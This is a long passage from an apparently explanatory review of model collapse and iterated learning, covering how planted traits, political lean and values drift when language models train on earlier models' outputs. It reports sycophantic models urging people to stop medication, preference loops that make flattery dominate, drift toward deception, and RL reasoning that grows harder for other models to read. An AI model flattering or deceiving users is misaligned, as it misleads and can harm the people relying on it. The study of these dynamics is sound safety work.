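The results also don't settle whether chains amplify the biases in a model's prior, as Ren and colleagues' theory holds, or merely return to the prior. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the starting models hardly had. Before any training, Qwen3-4B scored about 2 out of 100 for hopelessness and Llama about 4.5. Under either theory, a planted trait like this should lose ground to the model's ordinary behavior, so the fading traits fit both. The experiment is more direct evidence against a simpler worry, that a model trained on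 its own output will do more of whatever it happened to be doing.

### When a trait did grow

Growth in restarted chains was fragile. With 24 starting examples, the superstitious optimism grew, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. When Roe and colleagues repeated the growing cases with new random seeds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the chain's first model, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained it.

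That second figure probably makes the growth look more accidental than it was. Hopelessness depended so steeply on the number of starting examples that two more could raise the first model's score from 5 to 40. Many retrained models never acquired the trait, so it could not grow. When the first model was kept the same, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 repeats, so some starting models do reliably lead to growth, which neither theory of the prior predicts.

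As a trait grew stronger, the text usually became less coherent. By the last rounds, one chain of "lucky" models was answering almost entirely in emojis, which the judge scored as close to the maximum for luck. Models with the "hopeless" trait got stuck repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues describe this loss of coherence as a natural shield, because people would probably notice a model that writes only emojis and stop using it. Their own sycophancy results weaken this argument, because some of those models remained fluent on the surface while encouraging people to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

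The shield was also weaker in the continued chains, where the judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high as the traits grew, although sentences became very short. These chains differ from simple imitation because DPO rewards each generation for moving away from the original model's answers, and because the weights carry over, each round starts where the last one ended. When the researchers reset the weights in each round, the growth almost disappeared. A continued chain trained on documents without DPO also showed no significant growth, so carrying the weights over was not enough by itself.

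The continued chain with DPO is closer than the others to what happens when a developer keeps updating one model on users' preferences. But in Roe and colleagues' version the newer model always wins the comparison, whereas real users might stop preferring it once the trait became irritating. The study also used small data sets and single-question conversations, and based each trait score on only 12 questions.

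### Political and moral values

The best evidence about values in a chain concerns politics, which is closer than optimism or mystical language to most of what people mean by values. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran chains of 20 generations on tweets by United States senators. In each generation they fine-tuned a fresh small model on a mixture of human-written and model-written tweets, then used a larger model to rate the political lean of the small model's output. They varied the share of left-wing tweets in the human data from none to all.

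The tweets generally became more neutral. Extreme posts on both sides became less common and neutral ones more common, while the shares of moderately left-wing and right-wing posts stayed about the same. The average lean shrank when the human tweets leaned strongly left or right, grew when they leaned moderately left, and reversed when they leaned moderately right. A single end point slightly left of centre would account for all of these results, since a chain moving towards it becomes more left-wing if it starts between the centre and that point, and crosses the centre if it starts moderately right. This would resemble a drift towards a shared prior, but Kovač and colleagues did not measure the models' political expectations separately, and the judge may have a lean of its own.

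An older experiment had the opposite result. Roe and colleagues cite work by Ze Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2, a 2019 model, became more politically biased as it trained repeatedly on political documents it had written. Bias can also grow while a model still seems competent. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), repeated training on synthetic text generally widened the gap between men and women in how accurately a model identified their occupations from their biographies. This happened before the model's score on a general knowledge test fell significantly.

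All of these measure a model's writing or its accuracy, and a model that imitates senators' tweets does not necessarily favour their policies when someone asks for advice. Two studies tested preferences more directly, but over only one round of teaching, from teacher to student. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) extended the owl experiment to preferences for politicians and actors, and found that the strength of transmission varied across traits and tasks. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models the survey opinions of particular groups, such as Democrats or Republicans, and had them answer school mathematics and other ordinary questions. Students from three model families moved towards their teachers' opinions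 after training on those answers alone.

Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning exaggerates majorities. When 70 per cent of the training answers matched one group's views, the model sided with that group more than 70 per cent of the time on the questions it had trained on. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. If this happened in every generation, a modest majority could become nearly unanimous within a few rounds, much as it did in Smith's simulated populations. The senators' tweets became more neutral instead, but nobody has run the survey opinions through a chain.

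None of these experiments involved passing a moral judgement, such as when it is acceptable to lie, from one generation to the next. The closest traits were misanthropy and reckless financial advice, both of which the researchers planted themselves. No one has yet tested whether a chain would preserve the moral views that a model acquired in its ordinary training.

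## Can outside data or selection change where a chain ends?

The owl chains received nothing from outside after their first teacher, but commercial developers rarely train models this way. In each generation they can add outside data, meaning data the chain did not produce, such as human text or measurements of the world. They also discard answers that users or graders dislike. Either practice can change where a chain ends as well as how fast it gets there, and cognitive scientists had begun to work out the conditions for this long before chatbots existed.

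### Learners who also see the world

In 2009 Aaron Beppu and Tom Griffiths used chains of learners to study when knowledge accumulates over generations, according to the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. Learners who observe the world for themselves can converge on the truth, but what they pass on matters.

Suppose A and B are theories about an island's climate. If A is true, nine days in ten are dry, and if B is true, nine in ten are wet. B is true, but every learner gives A a prior of 0.8. Each learner's teacher describes one typical day according to the teacher's own theory, and the learner observes one day herself. She treats both as equally good evidence and samples a theory from her posterior.

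If learners saw no days for themselves, the chain would end with 20 per cent of them believing B. When each learner sees one day, the share rises to 57 per cent and stays there. A learner who ignored her teacher and relied only on her own day would do better, believing B 63 per cent of the time, because the teacher's description partly reflects the prior they share and using it counts that prior twice.

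Griffiths and Kalish's proof explains why this chain stops short of the truth. A learner who has seen observation w behaves exactly like one whose prior is P(h | w) instead of P(h), so the chain now contains learners with different priors. Nine in ten have seen a wet day, which lowers their prior for A to 31 per cent. One in ten has seen a dry day, which raises it to 97 per cent, and these learners have disproportionate influence because their prior is more extreme.

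The outcome changes if each learner passes on the full posterior and the next learner uses it as a prior. The observations then add up as if one learner had seen them all. After nine wet days and one dry one, the odds on A have gone from 4 to 1 in favour to about 11 million to 1 against, and with more generations the probability of the true theory approaches 1.

*Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression* (Bryson, 2010) attributes to Beppu and Griffiths the claim that knowledge accumulates only if people communicate beliefs about hypotheses. Bryson objects that, if that were true, people could never have acquired the ability to communicate such beliefs, and that iterated learning already shows accumulation without it. The two sides may mean different things by accumulation. Kirby's chains accumulated structure that made a language easier to learn. The islanders need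 to accumulate facts about the weather, and a chain of samplers cannot do that by passing on single examples.

Restarted chains of language models also pass on only examples. Continued chains come closer to passing on a posterior, though their weights may not reflect the evidence correctly.

The world can also influence a chain through what people talk about. Let x be the subject of an utterance and y what the speaker says about it. The learner's posterior is then proportional to

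P(y | x, h) P(x | h) P(h)

If a learner assumes that speakers of every language are equally likely to bring up a subject x, then P(x | h) is the same for every hypothesis h and doesn't affect what she infers, so the chain returns to the prior. But she may expect speakers of languages with many words for snow to mention snow more often. In a snowy place, every generation will then take the frequent talk about snow as evidence for such a language, even though the weather is the reason for it. *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2014) shows that in this case the end point depends on the world as well as the prior. Outside data therefore moves the end point only if learners treat it as evidence about the hypotheses they are choosing between.

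### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues replaced the training data in every round. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let it accumulate, so each model trained on the original data and everything earlier models had written. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, the model's error then stays below a fixed limit however many generations pass, because the original data remains in the training set.

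A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose each generation estimates an average from batches of equal size, and let s² be the variance of an estimate from a single batch. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after n generations the variance is n s². If the batches accumulate, the random error in the nth batch is averaged over n batches, so it adds only s²/n². The total variance is

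s² (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65 s². After ten generations it is 1.55 s², compared with 10 s² under replacement. The real data makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total, but later models mostly repeat an estimate that was already good.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved a more general version of this result for models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Under standard assumptions, these models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. They also constructed cases where one of these assumptions fails and the models collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though the original data is still in the training set.

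### One real item per round

A developer could also discard old data but add some real data at each retraining. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studied this for exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. It was published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026.

In each round, a model produces M data points, and the researchers add m points from an outside source. They then fit the next model to the combined data, either by maximum likelihood or by also taking a prior into account, which makes the learner a maximiser. With no outside points and no prior, the model collapses to an extreme such as a coin that always lands heads, and the chance of each extreme depends on the starting data. Otherwise, for large M, the chain settles into a stationary distribution, if one exists:

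p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ)^(2u) × e^(−2m D(q, θ))

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and p₀ the prior, and u is 1 if the learner uses the prior and 0 if not. D(q, θ) measures how badly a model with those parameters describes the outside source q.

Because the prior appears squared, if it makes one parameter value twice as probable as another, a chain of such maximisers with no outside data spends four times as long near the first. This supports part of Ren and colleagues' claim that maximisers amplify a bias, but the chain still spends some time near the less probable value.

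The formula does not depend on M, the number of points the model writes each round, so one real point per round can prevent collapse even if the model writes a million. Each real point moves the next model by an amount proportional to 1/M, and random sampling adds variance proportional to 1/M each round, so the two effects stay in balance however large M is.

But preventing collapse is a modest achievement. For a coin, the formula implies that the model's probability of heads, p, has the long-run distribution

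p^(2mq − 1) × (1 − p)^(2m(1 − q) − 1)

where q is now the real coin's probability of heads. With one flip of a fair coin per round, both exponents are zero, so every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Such a chain no longer gets stuck at all heads, but its estimate is only about as accurate as three real flips would give. With ten real flips per round it is about as accurate as 21, whatever the model adds.

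The chain also needs a number of generations proportional to M/m to get there, where M is the number of items passed on per generation and m is the number of those that are real. If ten of 50,000 items are real, it needs thousands of generations. Over the few generations that a developer might train, the share of real data matters more than its amount.

A prior cannot always replace real data. Jangjoo and colleagues studied a model that counts random events, such as calls to a switchboard. They found that the chain collapsed to zero when the prior did not favour any value strongly enough to stop it, but a small amount of outside data prevented the collapse.

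King's College London's press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, links the result to systems from ChatGPT to self-driving cars. The paper's claims are more cautious, because neural networks have far more parameters than the classical theory behind its equations assumes.

### Replacing only part of the text

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) models the public stock of text as it fills with machine writing. It uses n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it by counting what followed those words in the existing text. In each round, a new model learns from the current text, and its output replaces a fraction α of that text.

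His theorem covers the simplest case, in which the model draws each word independently. As in the copying chains that Shumailov and colleagues analysed, a single word eventually takes over the whole text. Riis showed that a word that occurs k times in a text of M words disappears with probability

1 − k/M

whatever the value of α. Replacing a quarter of the text in each round instead of all of it makes random variation accumulate 2.3 times more slowly, but the rare words have the same chance of surviving in the end.

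This happens because the text kept in each round is a sample of the current text, which earlier models have already changed. If each round replaces a quarter of the words, only about 3 per cent of the original words remain after 12 rounds. Keeping some of the previous round's text is therefore very different from keeping the original text or adding new human writing.

Riis also ran the process on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using models that predicted each word from the two before it. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47 per cent of the distinct words remained. When each round replaced only half the text, 84 per cent remained, and when it replaced a quarter, 86 per cent did.

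These figures fit the theorem poorly. It implies that a word that occurs only once has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving 12 rounds if all the text is replaced each round and 17 per cent if half is, so the two settings should lose similar numbers of words. The mismatch may have arisen because the program kept the same passages in every round, so part of Doyle's own text was never replaced. In that case, the experiment was closer to a test of keeping the original data.

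### Why the results seem to disagree

Some researchers conclude that collapse is easy to avoid, and others that it is almost inevitable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a 2026 survey, reports that when training mixes real and synthetic data, the safe share of synthetic data has an upper limit that depends on the task. One reason for such a limit is that training in practice often pushes models in a particular direction, instead of only adding random error.

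*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) analyses repeated training on text that a model samples at a temperature low enough to exaggerate its preferences. A single output comes to dominate the data. According to the paper, its results hold even if each round adds a limited amount of external data.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 can overwhelm real data, as the coin example shows. At a temperature of 0.8, a model that gives heads a 60 per cent chance writes heads 62 per cent of the time. Suppose the real coin is fair, real flips make up a tenth of each round's data and the samples are large. The chain then settles at about 88 per cent heads or 88 per cent tails, depending on which side of 50 per cent it started. It returns to a fair coin only if real flips make up more than 20 per cent of the data. As M grows, this push does not shrink as random error does, so a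 fixed number of real flips cannot counteract it.

The table compares the assumptions.

| What joins the newest model's text in each round | How the next model learns | Where the chain ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Samples from its posterior | The prior |
| Nothing | Maximum likelihood | An extreme, chosen by chance |
| Nothing | Takes the most probable parameters under a prior | The squared prior, in models where this gives a valid distribution |
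| A few fresh real items | Maximum likelihood | A spread around the real source, wide if there are very few items |
| All earlier data, including the original | Maximum likelihood, under standard assumptions | Close to the original data |
| Part of the previous round's text | Copies word frequencies | The same extremes as with full replacement |
| A small share of real data | Copies text written at a low temperature | Far from the real source |

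The end point is exactly the prior only in the first row. Liu and Han's models drifted less when a quarter or half of their pool was human text, but they ran for only five generations. The temperature example suggests that the answer for a longer chain could depend on whether the human share passes some threshold.

### Filters that add information

Filtering can bring in information without adding a single human sentence, as Guo and colleagues' quality filter and Ren and colleagues' rule-checking program did.

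Riis proved a version of this for his n-gram models, which he let look several words ahead before choosing the next one. Under what he calls descriptive selection, the models publish what the current text makes likely. Looking ahead eventually stops helping them, because the only patterns left in the text are those that a model with a short memory can produce by itself. Under normative selection, text survives according to a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty, and longer patterns can last indefinitely. The proof assumes that the standard requires such patterns and that it gradually favours text more the better the text meets it, without a sharp cut-off.

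Riis points out that if a strict standard allows only finished proofs and working programs into the record, later models can learn what success looks like, but they lose the failed attempts that might have taught them how to search for it.

### Choosing what people prefer

Many developers filter by preference instead of correctness. In the usual mathematical model, which *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) adopts, a generative model offers several candidates and a person chooses one with probability

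e^(r(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ e^(r(xⱼ))

where r(xᵢ) is the reward, a number for how much people like candidate i. The next model trains on the chosen candidates. Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a loop converges on outputs that maximise the preference, as *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* reports.

Suppose a tenth of a model's answers flatter the user. It writes two answers to each question, and when one flatters and the other doesn't, users choose the flattering one 60 per cent of the time. If the share of flattering answers is p, the next model's share is

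p + 0.2 p (1 − p)

After ten rounds, 43 per cent of answers flatter the user, and after 22 rounds 90 per cent do. Eventually all of them do, even though users only mildly prefer flattery. Neither the prior nor the starting share affects this end point, provided that some answers flatter at the start. This condition is needed because people can only choose from what the model writes.

Human data can limit the drift. If human answers make up a tenth of the training data in each round, and a tenth of those answers are flattering, the model settles at 55 per cent flattering answers. If human answers make up three tenths, it settles at 16 per cent. The 2025 analysis also treats a fixed reference distribution as a stabiliser, and lets individual preferences vary.

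Users and developers may also prefer different outputs. In *The Alignment Game* (2026), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues describe a loop in which a Model Owner decides which outputs the model should learn from and a Public User decides which outputs people share and keep. Depending on how closely their preferences match, the loop can collapse onto a consensus, compromise on outputs both like, or refine itself in a lopsided way.

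They also proved that no loop of this kind, based on comparisons between pairs of outputs, can at once preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and be independent of its starting point. The flattery example, for instance, is independent of its starting point but loses its diversity.

A loop that uses several rewards can preserve more diversity. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), by the same researchers, proves that under certain conditions such a loop converges on a stable mix of the outputs that different rewards favour. The mix satisfies a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, each raised to the power of that party's weight. For example, suppose two groups with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 each value only their own kind of answer. If p is the share of answers that suit the larger group, the product p^0.7 × (1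 − p)^0.3 is greatest when p is 70 per cent.

These mathematical results describe idealised loops in which a model reproduces its training data faithfully, so they leave out most of what earlier experiments found about learners' own tendencies. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* relaxes a different assumption, that a model trains only on its own outputs, and finds that well-intentioned curation can backfire when several models learn from each other.

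### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is also a form of selection, but it can lead a model to outputs that it hardly ever produced before. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied a version in which a program checks only whether the final answer is correct. Recent models often write out their reasoning before answering, and any wording that leads to the right answer earns the reward. They prove that this training does not limit how far the reasoning can drift from human language, whereas training on fixed examples does.

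The researchers trained three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school mathematics problems. They trained each model by reinforcement learning with five random seeds and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions with five more. To test whether the reasoning was still readable, they showed other models part of it, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. These readers were three ordinary chatbots and the other four runs of the same model and method.

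The table shows how much easier the reinforcement-learning runs were to read than the fine-tuned ones, over all lengths of partial reasoning. A negative score means the reinforcement-learning runs were harder to read.

| Model | Ordinary chatbots as readers | Other runs as readers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to find new behaviour, and their reasoning became harder to follow. The pattern held when Sullivan and Koller compared Llama and Gemma runs with similar accuracy, so better performance at mathematics does not explain it.

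Models from the other Llama and Gemma runs also had difficulty following the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, even though all the runs started from the same weights and trained on the same problems. If the base model's prior, which strongly favours ordinary language, had determined the outcome, the runs should have stayed close to that language and to each other.

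Even under Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, however, separate chains can hold different hypotheses at any one time, so disagreement between five runs is not enough to refute the theorem. One run's output could also be hard for models from other runs to read because all the runs became vaguer, not because they diverged. The fine-tuned runs imitated the same written solutions, which would have kept them similar. Each run was also a single round of training, so nobody knows whether a later generation that learned from one of these models would keep its peculiar language. The safest conclusion is that reward can move a model away from its prior, and that chance may affect where it ends up.

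### Outside data that the models have changed

The outside source has been fixed in the cases so far, but people read what models write, and this may change the text and preferences they supply to the next model. Roe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Qiu and colleagues on users whose preferences drift towards the tendencies of the models they use. Its lock-in hypothesis is that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people and learn them from people again, until the beliefs are entrenched and opinion is less diverse. This could lock in false beliefs as well as true ones.

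Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's answers on some question favour one view, compared with 40 per cent of human writing. In each round, the model moves a tenth of the way towards the human figure. If people never change, the model ends at 40 per cent, wherever it started. If people also move a twentieth of the way towards the model in each round, both end at about 53 per cent.

In general, if the model moves a fraction λ towards people and people move a fraction c towards the model, both end at

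(c × the model's starting share + λ × people's starting share) / (c + λ)

The model's starting point again affects where the chain ends, because people now carry part of it forward. The model and its users agree perfectly at the end, so comparing the model only with current human opinion would reveal nothing wrong. Rainfall measurements, by contrast, do not move towards a model's forecasts.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (October 2026) analyses a loop in which people select a model's outputs while their preferences change along with the model. It identifies drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity as the risks, and finds that letting preferences change alters the possible end points. It also gives a method for steering the loop towards a chosen end point by selecting which reference data to mix in and how much. Using the method requires deciding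 on the end point beforehand and having reference data that the loop has not changed.

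## What does the theory predict for the values of later models?

Griffiths and Kalish proved their result for learners who choose among languages. Applying it to the values of language models requires deciding what corresponds to the language, the utterances and the bottleneck. These choices are debatable, but they lead to definite predictions, which differ between kinds of chain.

### From languages to values

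For values, a hypothesis is a disposition to answer a family of questions in a certain way. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measure this by asking a model questions on a topic such as immigration and having GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The model's value on the topic is the average probability of each stance, for example 60 per cent support, 30 per cent neutral and 10 per cent opposition. On this measure, a hypothesis is one such set of percentages.

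The disposition has to be broader than any single answer. Liu and colleagues trained models on some survey questions and tested them on others. The models' opinions shifted on the untrained questions too, though by less. If every answer were a separate hypothesis, training on some questions would not have changed the answers to others.

Here, the data is whatever the older model writes for the newer one. The older model's judgements are harder to classify. They count as data if the newer model learns to imitate them, and as selection if they determine which of its answers are rewarded.

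The bottleneck for a value is the amount of evidence about it in the data, which can be tiny even when the data set is huge. Suppose a model writes 50,000 answers for its successor, and only three of them would be different if the model were willing to deceive its users. Then only those three answers are evidence about its honesty. In the two-language example, the half-life was 4.9 generations with three utterances and about 290 with ten. A chain of models trained on such data could therefore stay polite almost indefinitely but lose its honesty within a few generations.

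This is probably too pessimistic, because answers on other subjects also contain some evidence. In Liu and colleagues' study, for instance, teacher models passed on opinions through answers to ordinary test questions. Nobody knows how to add up such faint evidence, so nobody can calculate how wide the bottleneck is for a real value.

The theory is hardest to apply to values because no one has measured a model's prior over them, as Zhu and Griffiths did for GPT-4's expectations about lifespans, coins and cakes. The nearest substitute is *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024), which reports that models kept favouring harm avoidance and fairness whatever persona the prompt assigned, while their views on authority varied more. That looks like a strong prior on harm avoidance and fairness and a weak one on authority. But chatbots have also been fine-tuned, so the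 preference may come from their developers and not from pretraining.

### A chain that restarts from a human-trained base

A restarted chain should drift back to the values of its base model, losing a value that fine-tuning added just as it would lose a pirate style. The later models would not necessarily become worse, because the base model imitates a mixture of human writers.

That mixture includes a good deal of moral knowledge. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four models label moral judgements without human examples, using an algorithm that looks for mutually coherent labels. The labels were more accurate than those of ordinary chatbots on two collections of moral questions, and fine-tuning on them worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human labels. A base model can therefore often tell what people would call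 wrong, but it might still do it, since it has also learned to imitate liars.

A base model's values can also become outdated. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) distinguishes between chains losing knowledge and chains keeping outdated knowledge. The paper is about facts, but a chain that kept returning to a base model trained in 2024 would also keep returning to the moral opinions of 2024.

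Research on fine-tuning gives some independent evidence that models are pulled back towards their pretrained state. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a trained model to two springs joined end to end. The pretraining data is the stiff spring, because there is so much of it, and the fine-tuning data is the weak one, which stretches further under the same force. According to the paper's theorem, further training on something else worsens the model's fit to each data set roughly in inverse proportion to its size. If a model saw a thousand times more text in pretraining than in fine-tuning, its fit to the fine-tuning data would deteriorate about a thousand times faster. In the paper's experiments, performance on the fine-tuned behaviour fell quickly until the model was close to its pretrained state, and then fell much more slowly. *Alignment Dynamics in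 LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same rapid return however long the original fine-tuning had lasted.

These experiments trained one set of weights further, as a continued chain does, but on data that was unrelated or opposed to the desired behaviour. In a chain, the new data comes from a model that still has the value to some extent. So there is good evidence that further training can pull a model back toward its base, but not that this would happen when the data supports the value.

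A chain that restarts from a finished chatbot should drift towards the chatbot's values instead. If each generation uses a different base model, as commercial releases usually do, the chain resembles the mixed populations in which extremists had outsized influence. One new base model with a strong prior about some value could undo what several generations had carefully passed on.

### A chain that trains from random weights

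If every model in the chain is pretrained from random weights on its predecessor's text, the theory predicts that the chain will drift towards the biases of the architecture and optimiser.

*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation that suggests how strong this effect can be. Each generation consisted of ten small neural networks that learned the meanings of quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some", from the previous generation. The meanings were random at first, but over 300 generations they became almost entirely monotone across many settings. "At least three" is monotone because it remains true if one adds more objects of the right kind, whereas "exactly three" is not. Monotone meanings are modestly easier for an individual network to learn, and this advantage compounded over the generations.

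It is hard to say how such a bias would affect values, because an untrained network has no leaning toward or against honesty. It may learn simple dispositions more easily than complicated ones. In that case "never reveal a secret" would outlast "never reveal a secret unless someone is in danger", just as regular verbs outlasted irregular ones in Guo and colleagues' models, though this is a guess by analogy. A clearer consequence is that later models could not recover a value that had dropped out of the text completely.

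Developers still include a great deal of human writing in pretraining, so real models are some distance from this case.

### Favouring the likeliest answer

If a model always gives its most probable answer, its successor cannot learn how uncertain it was. If the model supports a policy with a probability of 51 per cent and opposes it with 49 per cent, the successor sees only support. Riis points out that publishing only the most likely continuation makes a text ecosystem unstable near ties, because a small change in probability can reverse the answer that later models read.

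Low temperatures have the same effect more gradually. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two answers. If a stance starts at 60 per cent and each student copies its teacher's text faithfully, its share rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96. The stance that starts slightly ahead gains share, and it may not be the one the prior favours.

Sampling the teacher's text at a temperature of 1 might not prevent this, because fine-tuning also exaggerates majorities. Liu and colleagues still found the effect when they measured the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers, so the student may behave partly like a maximiser whatever the teacher does. The effect was smallest when training ended with reinforcement learning.

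Ren and colleagues, who apply iterated learning directly to alignment, think it could help or harm. If a model's prior slightly favours a good disposition over a bad one, sampling will produce bad answers almost half the time, while always choosing the most likely answer will remove all variety. A chain could concentrate the model's probability on the good disposition while preserving many ways of expressing it. But the chain would also discard a second good disposition that was only slightly less probable. Ren and colleagues recommend starting with a good prior, adding a phase that rules out bad hypotheses, and stopping the chain in time.

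### Values that a model seldom expresses

Values that appear in few answers are the most likely to drop out by chance, as rare words are. If a value appears with probability p in each answer, Riis's formula gives the chance that it is absent from M answers as

(1 − p)^M

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 shows a model's willingness to report a crime by its employer, and the successor trains on 20,000 answers. The chance that none of them shows it is about 14 per cent. Over ten generations, the chance that this happens at least once is 77 per cent, even if every successor that sees the value in its training answers goes on to show it at the original rate. A value that appears in one answer in a hundred would practically never be missing from the training answers.

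When the evidence is missing, the next model relies on its prior. In a restarted chain, it ends up with the base model's attitude to crime at work, which may be close to the lost value or far from it.

How often a value appears has little to do with how much it matters. Few users ask for help making a weapon, so a random sample of conversations contains few refusals. Developers can correct for this by adding relevant requests to the training prompts, but only for values they have thought of. This widens the bottleneck for those values without changing the total amount of data.

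### How much selection would hold a value in place

The theory can also be used to estimate how strongly a developer must intervene to stop a value from drifting. This calculation is an original illustration, not a published result, and its starting figures are assumptions. Suppose the prior gives a model a 20 per cent chance of having a desirable value, and the developer wants 90 per cent of its models to have it in every generation. Each generation learns from three revealing answers, as in the two-language example, so transmission preserves 0.87 of the distance from the prior (0.8675 before rounding).

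Without selection, the share in the next generation is

0.2 + 0.8675 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.807

The odds that a model has the value have dropped from 9 to 1 to about 4.19 to 1. To restore them, selection must multiply the odds by

9 / 4.19 = 2.15

and it must do so in every generation. The table repeats the calculation for other bottlenecks.

| Revealing answers per generation | Distance from the prior that transmission keeps | Factor by which selection must multiply the odds | Share with the value ten generations after selection stops |
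|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 6.7 | 20% |
| 3 | 87% | 2.15 | 37% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1.02 | 88% |

The required selection also grows steeply with the target. With three revealing answers, holding the value at 50 per cent would take a factor of 1.17, while holding it at 99 per cent would take a factor of almost 13.

A factor of 2.15 is not very hard to reach. If a developer trains many candidate models and tests each one before using it to teach the next generation, a test that passes 95 per cent of the candidates with the value and 44 per cent of those without it would be enough. The same arithmetic applies if the developer tests the answers of one model instead. If a judge compares two answers to each question and only one shows the value, she has to choose that one about 80 per cent of the time.

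The figure of 0.87 is plausible for at least one trait, since the owl chains kept between 0.86 and 0.93 of their preference per generation. But the rate is not constant. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* finds that how easily a word disappears depends on how many copies of it the data contains, so a rate measured on one data mixture is inaccurate for another.

Filters on a teacher's answers, human or AI graders in reinforcement learning, and tests before release could all do this selecting in a real training pipeline. A written constitution would count if graders used it to choose between answers. New demonstrations by people are outside data, but they can serve the same purpose.

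It is less certain whether the usual training methods select for values. Bhatia and colleagues found that in widely used preference data, the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed almost the same values. Such data multiplies the odds of a value by a number close to one, even if it teaches a model to be helpful. They conclude that preference training rarely changes the values set by supervised fine-tuning, though their own table includes larger shifts, such as one algorithm making answers on climate change 27 percentage points more supportive. When they built data in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training did change the model's values, in ways that depended on the algorithm.

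Selection also has to work for every value separately. Suppose a developer cares about ten independent values, and 81 per cent of candidates keep each one after transmission. Only 12 per cent of candidates would then have all ten. If selection restored each value to 90 per cent, 35 per cent would have all ten. Real values probably come in clusters, which would raise both figures. But any value that nobody tests for has a selection factor of one, so it drifts back to the prior.

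### Expecting drift to the prior

Researchers who expect later models to return to their prior can cite a theorem, the chains of people who mostly ended on the relation they found natural, and Ji and colleagues' experiments, in which models tended to revert toward their pretraining. Their best argument is that the prior influences learning in every generation, but the starting data is used only in the first.

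*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured the values of several generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama models and found that the values became more concentrated over time, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. The paper attributes this partly to larger-scale pretraining, which it says solidifies the model's internal prior, and also finds that alignment training redirects a model's values. This does not clearly support the theory's predictions, because these models are not a chain in the theory's sense, and their developers changed the size, data and training methods at once, any of which could have narrowed the values.

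One test would be to plant opposite values in two copies of the same base model and run a restarted chain from each. If the chains levelled off at different places, and stayed there for much longer than the half-life estimated from their early generations, the expectation that they converge would be wrong. The owl chains would be close to such a case if their preference does level off.

### Expecting little change after the first round

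Roe and colleagues offer a more reassuring view. Once a student has learned to write like its teacher, training a fresh copy on the student's text should produce much the same model. They infer that a new generation cannot reliably show a trait more strongly than the previous one did. Most of their restarted chains fit this prediction.

A slow drift to the prior would look the same over 20 rounds, but the difference may hardly matter to a developer who expects to train only five or ten more generations. It matters more for a value that shows up in few answers.

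The owl preference kept falling after the first round, which already counts against a strong version of this expectation. For openly expressed traits, a steady rise or fall over, say, a hundred rounds in which each model passed on plenty of examples would count against it. So would a majority opinion that grew with every round, which Liu and colleagues' results suggest might happen.

### Expecting values to follow whatever selects

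On a third view, the prior matters little because developers and users never let a chain run without selecting among its outputs. Falahati and colleagues make this argument most precisely. In their loop, if the owner and the public want incompatible things, the owner determines the range of outputs that remain, and the public only chooses among them.

Suppose a model starts with 60 per cent flattering answers, 30 per cent tactful ones and 10 per cent blunt ones. The owner likes tactful and blunt answers equally and dislikes flattery, while the public likes flattery best and tactful answers next. In the long run, only tactful answers remain. If the public were indifferent between tactful and blunt answers, the model would end with 75 per cent tactful and 25 per cent blunt, because their ratio of three to one never changes. Selection therefore preserves the starting ratio between two kinds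 of answer when neither the owner nor the public prefers one to the other.

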